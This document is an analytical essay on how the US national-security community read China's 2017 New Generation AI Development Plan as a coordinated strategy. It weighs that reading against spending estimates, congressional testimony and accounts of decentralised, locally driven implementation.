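# How the US national-security community read China's 2017 AI plan as a coordinated national strategy

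## China's 2017 AI plan and the comparison with Sputnik

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) on 20 July 2017. The plan set targets for Chinese AI in 2020, 2025 and 2030, by which time China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. Many American officials, commissions and think tanks read the plan as a single national strategy that Beijing could direct ministries, provinces and companies to carry out. Other specialists have argued that local governments and companies pursuing their own interests drive China's AI development, and that central plans mostly signal priorities. The disagreement matters for policy because the United States might sensibly respond differently to a centrally coordinated rival than to many cities and firms acting separately.

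The American reading of the plan developed around a comparison with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The shock led the United States to create NASA and to subsidise science education heavily. A "Sputnik moment" is any event that jolts a country into a similar national technology effort. The phrase was first applied to China, but within four months of the AIDP's release it was being applied to the United States.

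### What the State Council promised

China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with a covering notice telling every provincial government, every ministry and all the institutions under the council's direct control to "carefully implement" the plan. Within two weeks, four China specialists had published an English translation, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which sets out the plan's three steps.

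| Year | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | "world-leading levels", with China as "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

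The plan called for China's core AI industry to reach about $22 billion by 2020 and to grow almost sevenfold by 2030, to about $150 billion. The 2030 target was a trillion yuan, converted here at the exchange rate of the time.

The plan acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer leading researchers than it needed. Both sides of the later argument over whether the state or companies would close this gap can find support in the plan's principles. One principle invokes the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The next, headed "Market-Dominant", lets companies choose the technical route and makes government responsible for planning, guidance, policy support and regulation. The plan also provides for an implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology and for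 annual assessments. A short section on military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between the civilian sector and the armed forces, calls for AI to support command decisions and defence equipment.

One forerunner of the AIDP was Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan to raise domestic capability in ten advanced sectors, including robotics and intelligent manufacturing, and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, as CSET translates the title, followed in 2016 and set a goal of bringing China's overall AI technology and industry "to international parity" by 2018. In July 2017, before that deadline, the State Council acknowledged that a gap remained and set much the same goal for 2020, so the parity dates were aims that Chinese planners could revise.

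### A Sputnik moment for China

The first reports on the plan described China as the country that had received a Sputnik-like shock. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, in May 2017. On the day the AIDP was released, the New York Times published a report that AI Business reprinted as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Its reporters had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Both said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians, and described it as a sort of Sputnik moment that opened the way to new funding.

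Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) repeated the comparison, crediting the Times. The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) also used it, to make the point that China, not the United States, was getting the wake-up call this time. The following year Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, gave the story its best-known form in his book *AI Superpowers*. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the Lee Sedol games, and that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. He added that the excitement did not quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik.

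AlphaGo's 2016 defeat of Lee Sedol may well have hurried Chinese officials along and made funding easier to get, but the 2017 match, though closer to the AIDP's release, came too late to have shaped much of its text. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writing on AI, Elsa Kania (2017) found that Lee's defeat had prompted high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army. But she also noted that the head of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was promoting a national "China Brain" plan as early as 2015, before the Lee match. The AIDP's main research categories (big data, cross-media, swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence) also closely match the keywords of *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a 2016 paper by the Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe.

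### Schmidt's summary and the plan's text

Eric Schmidt turned the comparison round on 1 November 2017. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of an outside board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. The occasion was a summit at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Asked how the United States stood relative to China, he answered that he had read the Chinese strategy and that it was "pretty simple":

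> By 2020 they will have caught up.

He said China would be better than the United States by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He told the audience that the Chinese government had said so.

Schmidt's first line is a fair paraphrase, since being "in step with globally advanced levels" more or less means catching up, although the three steps don't mention any other country. His second line overstates the 2025 goal. The State Council aimed for a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, and Schmidt dropped the "some". For 2030, the plan did aim for a world-leading industry, but being a primary centre of innovation falls well short of dominating the industries of AI.

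The more consequential change is that Schmidt presented the plan's goals as predictions. The State Council was setting goals for its own officials, and it provided for annual assessments, a mid-course evaluation and "dynamic adjustment", as planners do when they might miss their goals. The English translation made the goals easy to read as predictions, since it puts most of them in the future tense, listing what China "will have achieved" by 2020. Later in the same session, a State Department official in the audience reminded Schmidt that "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020". Schmidt had said only that China would have caught up by then, but he did not correct the official and agreed that the prospect concerned him.

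Schmidt's own forecast was milder than either. Asked about the next five years, he assumed that the American lead would last through them, thought the two countries would "possibly" be level at the end, and found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. That puts parity at about 2022, two years after the date he had just quoted, so he evidently did not treat the plan's dates as a prediction. A Breaking Defense news report from the same day, *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*, made his forecast stronger. It had China catching up in about five years and then *passing* the United States "extremely quickly", but in the transcript Schmidt used those words about China *catching up*.

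He also did not want Washington to imitate Beijing. He preferred that the United States be "more like us", by which he meant paying for basic research and letting in foreign talent, including Iranian computer scientists. He doubted that limits on exporting AI would work, since knowledge of the mathematics was already widespread and there was no equivalent of fissile material to withhold. He questioned the premise when the State Department official spoke of an arms race. The lesson he took from 1957 came from the mobilisation that followed Sputnik. He thought the government, with private industry, had to declare these technologies important, and he did not care whether fear or leadership brought that about. This gave him a reason to quote the most alarming parts of China's plan, so his summary of the AIDP is better read as advocacy for an American strategy than as an assessment of the Chinese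 one.

### How the reading spread

Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, quickly agreed. He told Breaking Defense that the speech had made him think of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, banging his shoe at the United Nations and promising to bury the West. Asked whether Americans would make a great effort without a fright like the one in 1957, he replied, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind." He also called it "stunning" that the Chinese expected AI to raise their economic growth by 26 percent by 2030. Kania traced a matching figure for Chinese GDP to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. By the end of the month, Cohen (2017) reported for CNN, in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, that Work thought the country was already facing another Sputnik moment.

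Gregory Allen used the Sputnik analogy but saw a problem with it. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, a commentary of December 2017, he explained that the satellite had frightened Americans because it showed both that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. In AI they were still ahead. AlphaGo had therefore been a Sputnik moment for China, but the United States had not had one, and Allen feared that if it waited for one it would be too late. He wanted a surge in funding regardless. But he also overstated the plan, writing that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, when the State Council had set that goal for 2030.

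The most substantial work on the military side was Kania's report, which CNAS published in the same month as Schmidt's speech. Drawing on official plans, technical papers, and articles by Chinese officers and military academics, she described a PLA that expected war to become "intelligentized", with AI as central to it as information technology already was, and that could use military-civil fusion to benefit from private companies' progress. She recommended that the US respond with a "whole-of-nation strategy". But she also wrote that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy, that its leaders' views were not necessarily unified, and that China was short of experienced people and lagged in chips. She generally wrote "could" and "may" where others later wrote "will". Her material is good evidence of what Chinese officers hoped for and feared, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA could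 do.

A year later, the newspaper version no longer included such qualifications. In his Washington Post column *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.*, David Ignatius (2018) called China a "top-down command economy" that was steering funds and its most talented people into intelligent systems. The fuller text, which The Day ran as *China's lead on AI catching U.S. unprepared*, quotes Paul Scharre, the CNAS director who had interviewed Schmidt, stating the coordinated-strategy reading in one sentence: "China has a national strategy and is executing it." In a command economy, planners decide what firms produce, but the AIDP had left the choice of technology to companies. Ignatius offered no evidence about how China was carrying out its strategy. He quoted only Americans, who mainly described what Washington lacked.

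Schmidt and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the fullest statement in the August 2020 version of the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* By then Schmidt was chairing a national commission on AI, with Work as his deputy. In 2017 two unnamed professors had said that the Go defeat affected politicians. Allison and Schmidt, citing Kai-Fu Lee's book, wrote that President Xi Jinping personally reacted to it by declaring that China had to lead in AI, setting the targets and designating five companies as national champions. They called the result a "whole-of-nation campaign".

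Allison and Schmidt's account of how the campaign works is subtler than that phrase. They wrote that Xi recognised that entrepreneurial companies would have to lead, and that his performance targets gave more than a hundred large cities an incentive to compete in deploying cameras and road sensors. This coordination by incentive is close to what defenders of the decentralised account describe. The statistics they gathered are also mostly about companies and universities. Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, compared with 40% for American ones, and China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents (a count they advised treating with caution). These figures are strong evidence that China had become a serious competitor, but they do not show how much investors and engineers would have done without the plan. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep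 a narrow lead for another five years, after which China would "catch up and pass us quickly", whereas in 2017 Schmidt had expected the lead to run out around 2022.

Several of these commentators had ties to the same think tank, CNAS. It hosted Schmidt's speech and published Kania's report with a preface by Scharre. Allen was a fellow there, and CNAS lists Work among its senior staff. Their agreement in 2017 and 2018 is therefore weaker confirmation of the reading than agreement among the same number of unconnected authors would be.

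### Why the plan deserved attention

An analyst in 2017 nevertheless had good reasons not to dismiss the AIDP. As a State Council document, it bound ministries and provinces in a way that a single ministry's plan does not. By early 2018 the industry ministry had followed it with its own plan to 2020, which, according to DigiChina's *Translation*, included concrete metrics for progress. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) compared the AIDP to a Santa's list of wishes, but they warned against treating it as a paper exercise, because Chinese officials spend real political capital on drafting such texts and would put considerable resources into this one. Local governments were already acting. Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, had announced plans for a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017, a month before the AIDP came out.

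US analysts also pointed to the leadership's attention to AI. Kania noted that Xi had singled out AI and robotics as important to China's economic prospects, and that in the spring of 2017 Premier Li Keqiang included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time. Allen observed that Xi and other top leaders promoted the strategy at nearly every opportunity. Chinese officials' careers depend on reading such cues, so they carry more weight than a speech would in Washington. But they are better evidence that officials would launch AI projects than that the projects would succeed.

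The most important reason was China's record. Feldman (2017), writing for the supercomputing site TOP500, thought the State Council was following the same approach it had taken years before with supercomputers, which was to speed up the core technology, attract talent and draw on the expertise of domestic companies. That approach had worked. China had none of the world's 500 fastest machines in 2001, and Allison and Schmidt later counted 219, against 116 in the United States. Allen cited the national semiconductor plan of 2014, to which Beijing eventually allocated $150 billion over ten years. This precedent showed that a Chinese plan could have real money behind it, but it was weaker evidence that the money would produce results, since three years into that effort the State Council still listed high-end chips among the things China lacked.

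## Gregory Allen's 2019 report and the evidence on state spending

In February 2019, fourteen months after his Sputnik commentary, Gregory Allen published a fuller account of what Chinese leaders thought about AI. *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, issued by CNAS, drew on four trips he made to China in the second half of 2018. He attended the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua University co-hosts in Beijing, and the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference run by Chinese military and strategic institutes. He also went to a JP Morgan technology conference in Hong Kong and joined a fact-finding tour of Shenzhen. He met senior foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, government think-tank experts and company executives, some of whom spoke anonymously. He relied heavily on English translations of documents, many of them from DigiChina.

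Meetings like these are good evidence of what senior people believe, or at least of what they want a visiting American to think they believe. They are much weaker evidence that a ministry or a city has carried out its orders. It would take budgets, contracts and results to show that. The groups Allen listed do not include provincial or city officials, although he wrote that regional governments do most of the implementing. Some of his speakers also had a commercial interest in their forecasts. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at a large Chinese arms maker, told the Xiangshan Forum that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, which shows where his company hoped the market was going.

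### Evidence for a coordinated strategy

Allen called the AIDP and Made in China 2025 the core of China's AI strategy. In October 2018 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, which reserves such sessions for high-priority subjects. Xi said that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies and keep them "firmly grasped in our own hands". He was repeating the AIDP's aims of world leadership and self-reliance more than a year after it came out, which is strong evidence that the leadership had adopted them.

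Chinese officials also told Allen that they saw AI as a chance for military "leapfrog development", in which a country that is behind skips a generation of technology, as many poorer countries did by adopting mobile phones without building many landlines. The theory was that American companies and politicians with a stake in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft would slow the move to AI-enabled weapons, while China had less to protect and could threaten the carriers with cheap autonomous submarines. China's defence ministry opened two AI research centres in early 2018, and each soon had more than 100 researchers. By comparison, SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, had about 600.

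The part of Allen's report most relevant to coordination is its account of the Chinese government's dealings with companies like SenseTime. In 2018 the government named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as the country's "AI Champions". SenseTime executives told Allen that the title gave them a privileged place in setting technical standards, and confidence that state-owned enterprises would not compete with them. In return, he wrote, they had to cooperate extensively with the security services. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law lets the government compel such cooperation, and several executives said they felt growing pressure from Beijing.

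The law is a good reason to think that a Chinese company could not openly refuse a request from the intelligence services. It is weaker evidence about industrial strategy, because a power to demand help with intelligence work does not determine which products a company develops or whether they succeed. The champions' arrangement looks more like a bargain in which companies cooperate in exchange for protection from state competitors.

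### Evidence against it in the same report

Allen warned at the outset that any generalisation about China's leadership was "essentially guaranteed to oversimplify". He also wrote that regional governments "bear primary responsibility" for implementing Beijing's objectives, which is close to the decentralised account. But he also cited an analysis of Chinese technology policies by researchers at Tsinghua University, which found that Made in China 2025 was the most important basis for regional AI policies. This points partly the other way, because local governments were evidently basing their policies on a central plan, however they then implemented them.

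Allen gave markets much of the credit for China's progress. The Soviet Union had used illegally imported chipmaking equipment mainly for military purposes, and its industry never became competitive. China instead used foreign technology to build companies that could sell abroad, in keeping with the AIDP's market principle. Those companies still depended heavily on other countries. For example, DJI, the world's leading maker of consumer drones, wrote its flight software in Palo Alto, California.

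The weaknesses that Chinese experts described to Allen were substantial:

- **Talent:** The Tsinghua researchers counted 977 top AI specialists in China, against 5,518 in the United States.
- **Software:** None of the most popular machine-learning frameworks, the shared code on which developers build AI systems, came from China. SenseTime had announced its own more than two years earlier, but no computer scientist Allen met outside the company had heard of it.
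- **Chips:** China's most advanced manufacturers were only introducing in 2019 a production process that Intel and Samsung had reached in 2014.
- **Finance:** Investment in Chinese AI start-ups went to relatively few firms, and several leading Chinese investors suspected a bubble.

Allen still took the strategy seriously. He expected Beijing's policies to give China an advantage in many AI application markets within five years, barring an economic crisis in China or a major change in American policy. But he advised Washington to focus on American competitiveness, because it had more control over that than over China's.

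### Tens of billions of dollars

Allen wrote that national and local spending on AI to implement the two plans was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", although China did not publish a total. As evidence he cited the regional governments of Shanghai and Tianjin, which had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. The pledges total about $29 billion, so his claim holds if pledges count as spending.

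Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, had offered more dramatic figures in July 2018. She estimated total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion in 2017 and expected at least $70 billion by 2020, which implies growth of about 80% a year. She did not explain how she arrived at either number. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she also said that China wanted a domestic industry with $150 billion "in cash" by 2030, but the AIDP had set that figure as a target for the industry's size.

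Jamieson told her audience to compare American spending with China's. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) did so using an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI. But Jamieson had spoken of total spending in China, so the article compared a whole country's spending with that of one American department.

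### CSET's estimate for 2018

The most careful test of these claims came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) had no Chinese budget line for AI, so they took the finance ministry's figures for science and technology spending in 2018 and estimated what share of each part went to AI.

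For basic research, they used grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search identified 3.1% of the grant money as AI-related, while the foundation's own categories gave 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% with automation included. For applied research and development, they examined 594 sub-projects of the National Key R&D Programs. A strict set of keywords identified 22 as AI, and a generous set identified 85. Assuming that sub-projects within a programme received equal funding, they estimated AI's share at 3% to 13%, which they rounded to 3% to 10%.

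The defence estimate required more guesswork because the ministry had not said what 308.8 billion yuan of its science spending was for. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it might be military, that 60% of it went to research, and that AI's share was 1% to 10%.

| Type of research | Total spending, 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
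| Applied and experimental | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold said their certainty about the total was "very low" and asked readers to treat it only as a rough order of magnitude. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. China reported about $63 billion of public spending on all research in 2018, and they thought it implausible that AI accounted for that much of it. They put Chinese spending on the same order of magnitude as what the US government planned to spend in fiscal 2020, including nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon.

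Some press coverage made stronger claims than the researchers had. MIT Technology Review wrote that the numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative", a strong conclusion to draw from an estimate with a fourfold range. The Next Web (2019) replied that the split between military and civilian budgets was irrelevant, because the AI behind a fashion app could be adapted to guide missiles. That is a fair point about a country that practises military-civil fusion, but it does not increase the estimated total.

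### Guidance funds and what the figures measure

The pledges from Shanghai and Tianjin don't belong in a total for research, because both cities were setting up guidance funds. A government puts some of its own money into such a fund, seeks much more from companies and private investors, and uses the fund to buy stakes in businesses. The businesses can spend the money on marketing or offices as well as research.

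The funds also tend to fall short of their fundraising targets. By the end of 2018, Chinese authorities had announced more than a thousand funds with combined targets of over $1.7 trillion, but public reports suggested they had raised no more than a third of that amount. Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its target. Acharya and Arnold added that most funds spread their investments over as many as ten years, and that their managers often prefer established companies or industrial parks to risky start-ups.

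Even so, the two researchers tried to estimate how much reached AI companies. They found 48 funds with a plausible interest in AI and combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. If these funds had raised a third of that and invested a fifth of the proceeds in 2018, they would have invested about $40 billion that year, with perhaps 5% to 20% going to AI. That would put AI investment at $2 billion to $8 billion, though they suspected the true figure was lower.

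Allen overlooked these problems in remarks quoted on CSET's website. He compared Shanghai's $15 billion over ten years with $2 billion over five years for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and warned that a provincial government might outspend the US federal government. The annual figures are $1.5 billion for Shanghai and $400 million for DARPA. But DARPA accounts for only part of federal AI spending, and a tenth of Shanghai's target would have been about $150 million a year.

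CSET's estimate still does not refute the sentence in Allen's report. Acharya and Arnold estimated one year of public research spending, whereas Allen gave no period and, judging by his examples, included investment funds. Adding CSET's ranges for research and guidance funds gives roughly $4 billion to $16 billion for 2018, and a few years at that rate could easily reach tens of billions. Allen's total may well have been right, although "clearly" was too strong a word for a claim based on two fundraising targets. Jamieson's figures are harder to judge. They covered all spending on AI systems, so a low figure for public research does not contradict them, but there is little reason to rely on them without a method.

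### The objection from the Institute for Defense Analyses

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, doubted that anyone could calculate a credible national total. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, they sorted Chinese projects by the categories the US uses to report its own AI budget. They found only $138 million of civilian spending in 2018 that might be comparable with American figures, and called this a lower bound.

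Much of the gap between the two teams' figures comes from what they counted as AI. When Colvin and colleagues searched the National Key R&D Programs for AI-related words, they found 61 projects. After reading the descriptions, they judged that only 11 were mainly about AI. That put AI's share of the programs' money at 0.7%, well below CSET's 3% to 10%. Their test was narrow, however, because it excluded most robotics.

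Colvin and colleagues also objected to extrapolating from the programmes that CSET had sampled, which together accounted for only about a tenth of China's $60 billion in civilian research spending. Both teams had chosen programmes that they knew funded AI, which could make CSET's estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low if local governments, which may outspend Beijing on AI research, devote a larger share of their money to it. The objection seriously weakens the $2.0–8.4 billion range, but it does less to support the claim that China spent tens of billions a year, which would still have taken an implausibly large share of the country's research money.

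### Military contracts

In 2021, CSET published better evidence on military spending. *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI-related contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. AI and autonomy made up about 1.9% of the public contracts awarded between April and November. The report estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment, roughly as much as the US military.

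These records are among the best evidence that military-civil fusion was producing results, because they show purchases by the PLA. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and many had received capital, staff or equipment from the state, directly or indirectly.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Chinese state spending on AI has grown greatly since 2018. In June 2025 Bank of America projected total Chinese spending of $84 billion to $98 billion for the year, including $56 billion of public money, according to VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions*. If that projection is roughly right, the Chinese state now does spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI.

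China is unlikely to be spending $56 billion on AI research, because that would be about a third of its whole science and technology budget for 2025, which China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts at 1.24 trillion yuan. Much of the money probably goes into data centres, chips and stakes in companies. In 2026 the authorities were reportedly considering a further 2 trillion yuan over five years for AI data centres, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, but had not settled the details.

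The Chinese government therefore probably spends more on AI than the American government, while the United States as a whole outspends China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated American public contracts and grants for AI at a total of $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. BOFIT (2026), a Finnish research institute, found that investment by China's big internet companies was still an order of magnitude below American levels.

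American politicians often leave out the private money. In 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that China would get ahead if it invested $50 billion and "we're going to invest in nothing". Ritchie Frierson's *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority* (2024) cautions that this view of the competition can mislead. The older claim about research also still appears. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) says China is outstripping the United States by putting tens of billions into AI research, but the figures it cites are for research in every field and for an $8.2 billion investment fund.

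Guidance funds now come closer to their targets. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang reports that investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of the 10.39 trillion targeted, excluding infrastructure partnerships. They had not necessarily paid in the full amount. Even the second round of the national chip fund, which Allen had expected to invest 300 billion yuan, received only 204 billion.

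Wang also describes how national managers pass the money Beijing commits to regional funds, which pass it on to funds that private investors usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next promotion, so they crowd into whichever fields Beijing has just favoured. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and many of China's data centres have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. The same rush helped cut the price of using Chinese AI models by more than 90% and pushed their developers to find customers abroad. Wang concludes that the system both wastes capital and builds world-leading industries.

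## What the US-China commission heard about who directs Chinese AI

On 7 June 2019, four months after Allen's report came out, three specialists on Chinese AI testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The transcript, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), is a useful record of the argument because the witnesses disagreed with one another and several commissioners pressed them for evidence.

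Congress created the commission, known as the USCC, in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American national security. Its twelve members send Congress an annual report with recommendations and hold hearings through the year to prepare it. Witnesses submit written testimony in advance, speak for about seven minutes each and then take questions.

The two co-chairs opened the June hearing, on China's pursuit of AI, new materials and new energy, by describing a government-directed effort. Thea Lee spoke of the Chinese government's "systematic and policy-driven efforts" to secure a decisive advantage. Robin Cleveland called military-civil fusion "a whole of nation effort" and noted that since 2017 Xi had chaired a special body to coordinate government agencies and the military. This view was familiar on Capitol Hill, where a speaker at a House hearing during the previous Congress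 had said that China's national plans pointed to a "top-down government-driven agenda".

### Three witnesses

Jeffrey Ding, who led work on China at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, told the commissioners that China was not poised to overtake the United States. He blamed the impression that it was on an "AI abstraction problem," in which people use "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms and so can't say what a country is ahead in. For example, a House subcommittee had warned in 2018 that China's fast-growing investment in AI threatened American leadership, but its only evidence was China's research spending in all fields.

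Ding therefore compared the two countries on narrower measures.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications first filed at home and then abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| AI workers, broadly defined | 39,200 | 78,700 |
| Share of the world's AI experts, narrowly defined | 2% | 41% |
| Share of open-source AI software mainly developed there | 13% | 66% |
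| Facial-recognition patents in 2017 | 900 | under 150 |

Facial recognition was the exception. Ding said China led there partly because the state wanted more surveillance and its Ministry of Public Security shared data with companies. Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked whether the rest of his assessment was special pleading for the West. Ding replied that his software figures came from a Chinese government white paper, and that Chinese analysts tended to play down their own country's strengths. But he acknowledged that new kinds of AI chip might give latecomers an opening, and that China might put inventions to use faster even if Americans kept making more of them.

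His figures are good evidence that China was behind in the late 2010s, but they are little help in working out who was directing Chinese AI, because a country can carry out a well-coordinated strategy and still be behind.

Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses throughout the economy. According to CSET's summary of her testimony, she stressed skilled people and data, and recommended immigration reform and work on technical standards. Commissioner James Talent worried that Beijing would let Americans develop the foundations of AI and then steal them. Toner answered that a researcher could take a formula for rocket fuel home to China and use it immediately, but that much of America's strength in AI came from companies such as Google and Facebook, whose software platforms researchers used all over the world, and that this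 position could not be stolen. She also doubted that there would be a clear point after which it was too late to catch up.

Toner said that, of her fellow witnesses, Elsa Kania studied what China intended and hoped for, while Ding studied what it could do. She said China was clearly paying attention to AI, but the indicators suggested that it had "not yet had significant success".

Kania, by then affiliated with both CNAS and CSET, gave the co-chairs the most support. In her written testimony, she described the AIDP as the catalyst for "a whole-of-nation strategic initiative". Much of her evidence concerned the armed forces. In October 2017 Xi had told the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization", and the PLA's Academy of Military Science had since gathered several hundred researchers in a new institute that included an AI centre.

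Two commissioners, Michael McDevitt and Kenneth Lewis, asked Kania to prove that the PLA aimed to surpass the American military and not just equal it. McDevitt wanted a statement from Xi's own "lips or pen." Kania cited Xi's speeches since 2014, remarks by the general in charge of the military's science and technology commission, and a textbook from China's National Defense University. She conceded that the textbook only "implicitly" identified the United States as the leader to be overtaken. This is strong evidence of ambition, though Kamphausen pointed out that such ambitions are normal for the military of the world's second-largest economy.

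Kania was more cautious about coordination than her questioners. When Commissioner Andreas Borgeas referred to the "seamless synergy" between commercial, military and civic uses of technology in China, she replied that the system was "not seamless yet" and only aspired to be. She thought Xi was fighting inertia, since he had to head the military-civil fusion commission personally. Cleveland had cited the same commission that morning as evidence of a national effort. Both were probably right, because a leader seldom takes charge of a project himself unless he cares about it and others have been slow to carry it out.

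The testimony therefore supported the word "pursuit", but not the idea that all of China was already pursuing AI in a coordinated way. The commissioners still had grounds for worry. Jeffrey Fiedler recalled that the US government had misjudged how quickly China could modernise its military, and Kania said that specialists had once been deeply sceptical that the PLA could innovate at all. Ding, by contrast, thought Americans had overestimated Soviet technology when Sputnik was launched in 1957. He thought their response may have made war by miscalculation more likely, though it also led to the creation of DARPA's forerunner.

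### What "most analysts" thought

In its annual report that November, the USCC warned of uses of AI that could "provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare", and named Chinese firms and research institutes as the ones advancing them (TechNode, 2019). Lee had raised the same danger in her opening statement. But TechNode's summary also mentions China's inferior chip industry and shortage of talent, two weaknesses that the Chinese government had admitted in the AIDP.

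The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress, went further the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Sayler (2019) wrote that most analysts saw China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as having a distinct advantage over American efforts. The sentence became well known among critics because the political scientist Jinghan Zeng quoted it as an example of what he thought was wrong with the debate.

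Sayler may have correctly reported what most analysts believed, but her sentence presupposes that the effort was unified and that unity was a strength. Neither point was settled among people who studied China's AI policy closely. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, had already listed the "top-down and monolithic" Chinese approach as a myth. Ding thought the central government played an important guiding role, while ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments pursued their own interests.

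### Wishes, gifts and provincial plans

The four specialists who translated the AIDP had disagreed about it from the start, and published three separate readings in August 2017. Rogier Creemers, who had likened the plan to a Santa's list, argued that it was "not a moonshot". He said the Moon landing had been one clear goal, whereas the AIDP had many, and its drafters had included some passages only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thought Chinese planners were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

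Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a way for the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, to stay relevant. They expected private companies to make China a leader in several AI applications by 2030, perhaps without much help from the plan. Kania, the fourth translator, read it as a detailed national agenda that might help China overtake the United States. Since people who translated the plan together disagreed this much about it, its wording can't settle the question. What officials did next is better evidence.

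Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) contrasted AI with China's high-speed railways, which central officials had planned and state-owned companies had largely built, at a cost of about $360 billion in a decade. The AIDP's headline goals, by contrast, took up 530 words in English and were too abstract to guide a mayor. Another 6,704 words listed hundreds of things the government would like someone to develop, from maritime robots to smart fisheries. Sheehan compared these to gift ideas, with Beijing in effect telling local officials "surprise me".

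The State Council had just made AI a way for officials hoping for promotion to stand out. They could offer subsidies, buy AI products or host demonstration projects. A police branch in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people with security cameras. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered each company that moved in 5 million yuan in research subsidies. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and thought the method was better for enlarging an industry than for producing scientific breakthroughs.

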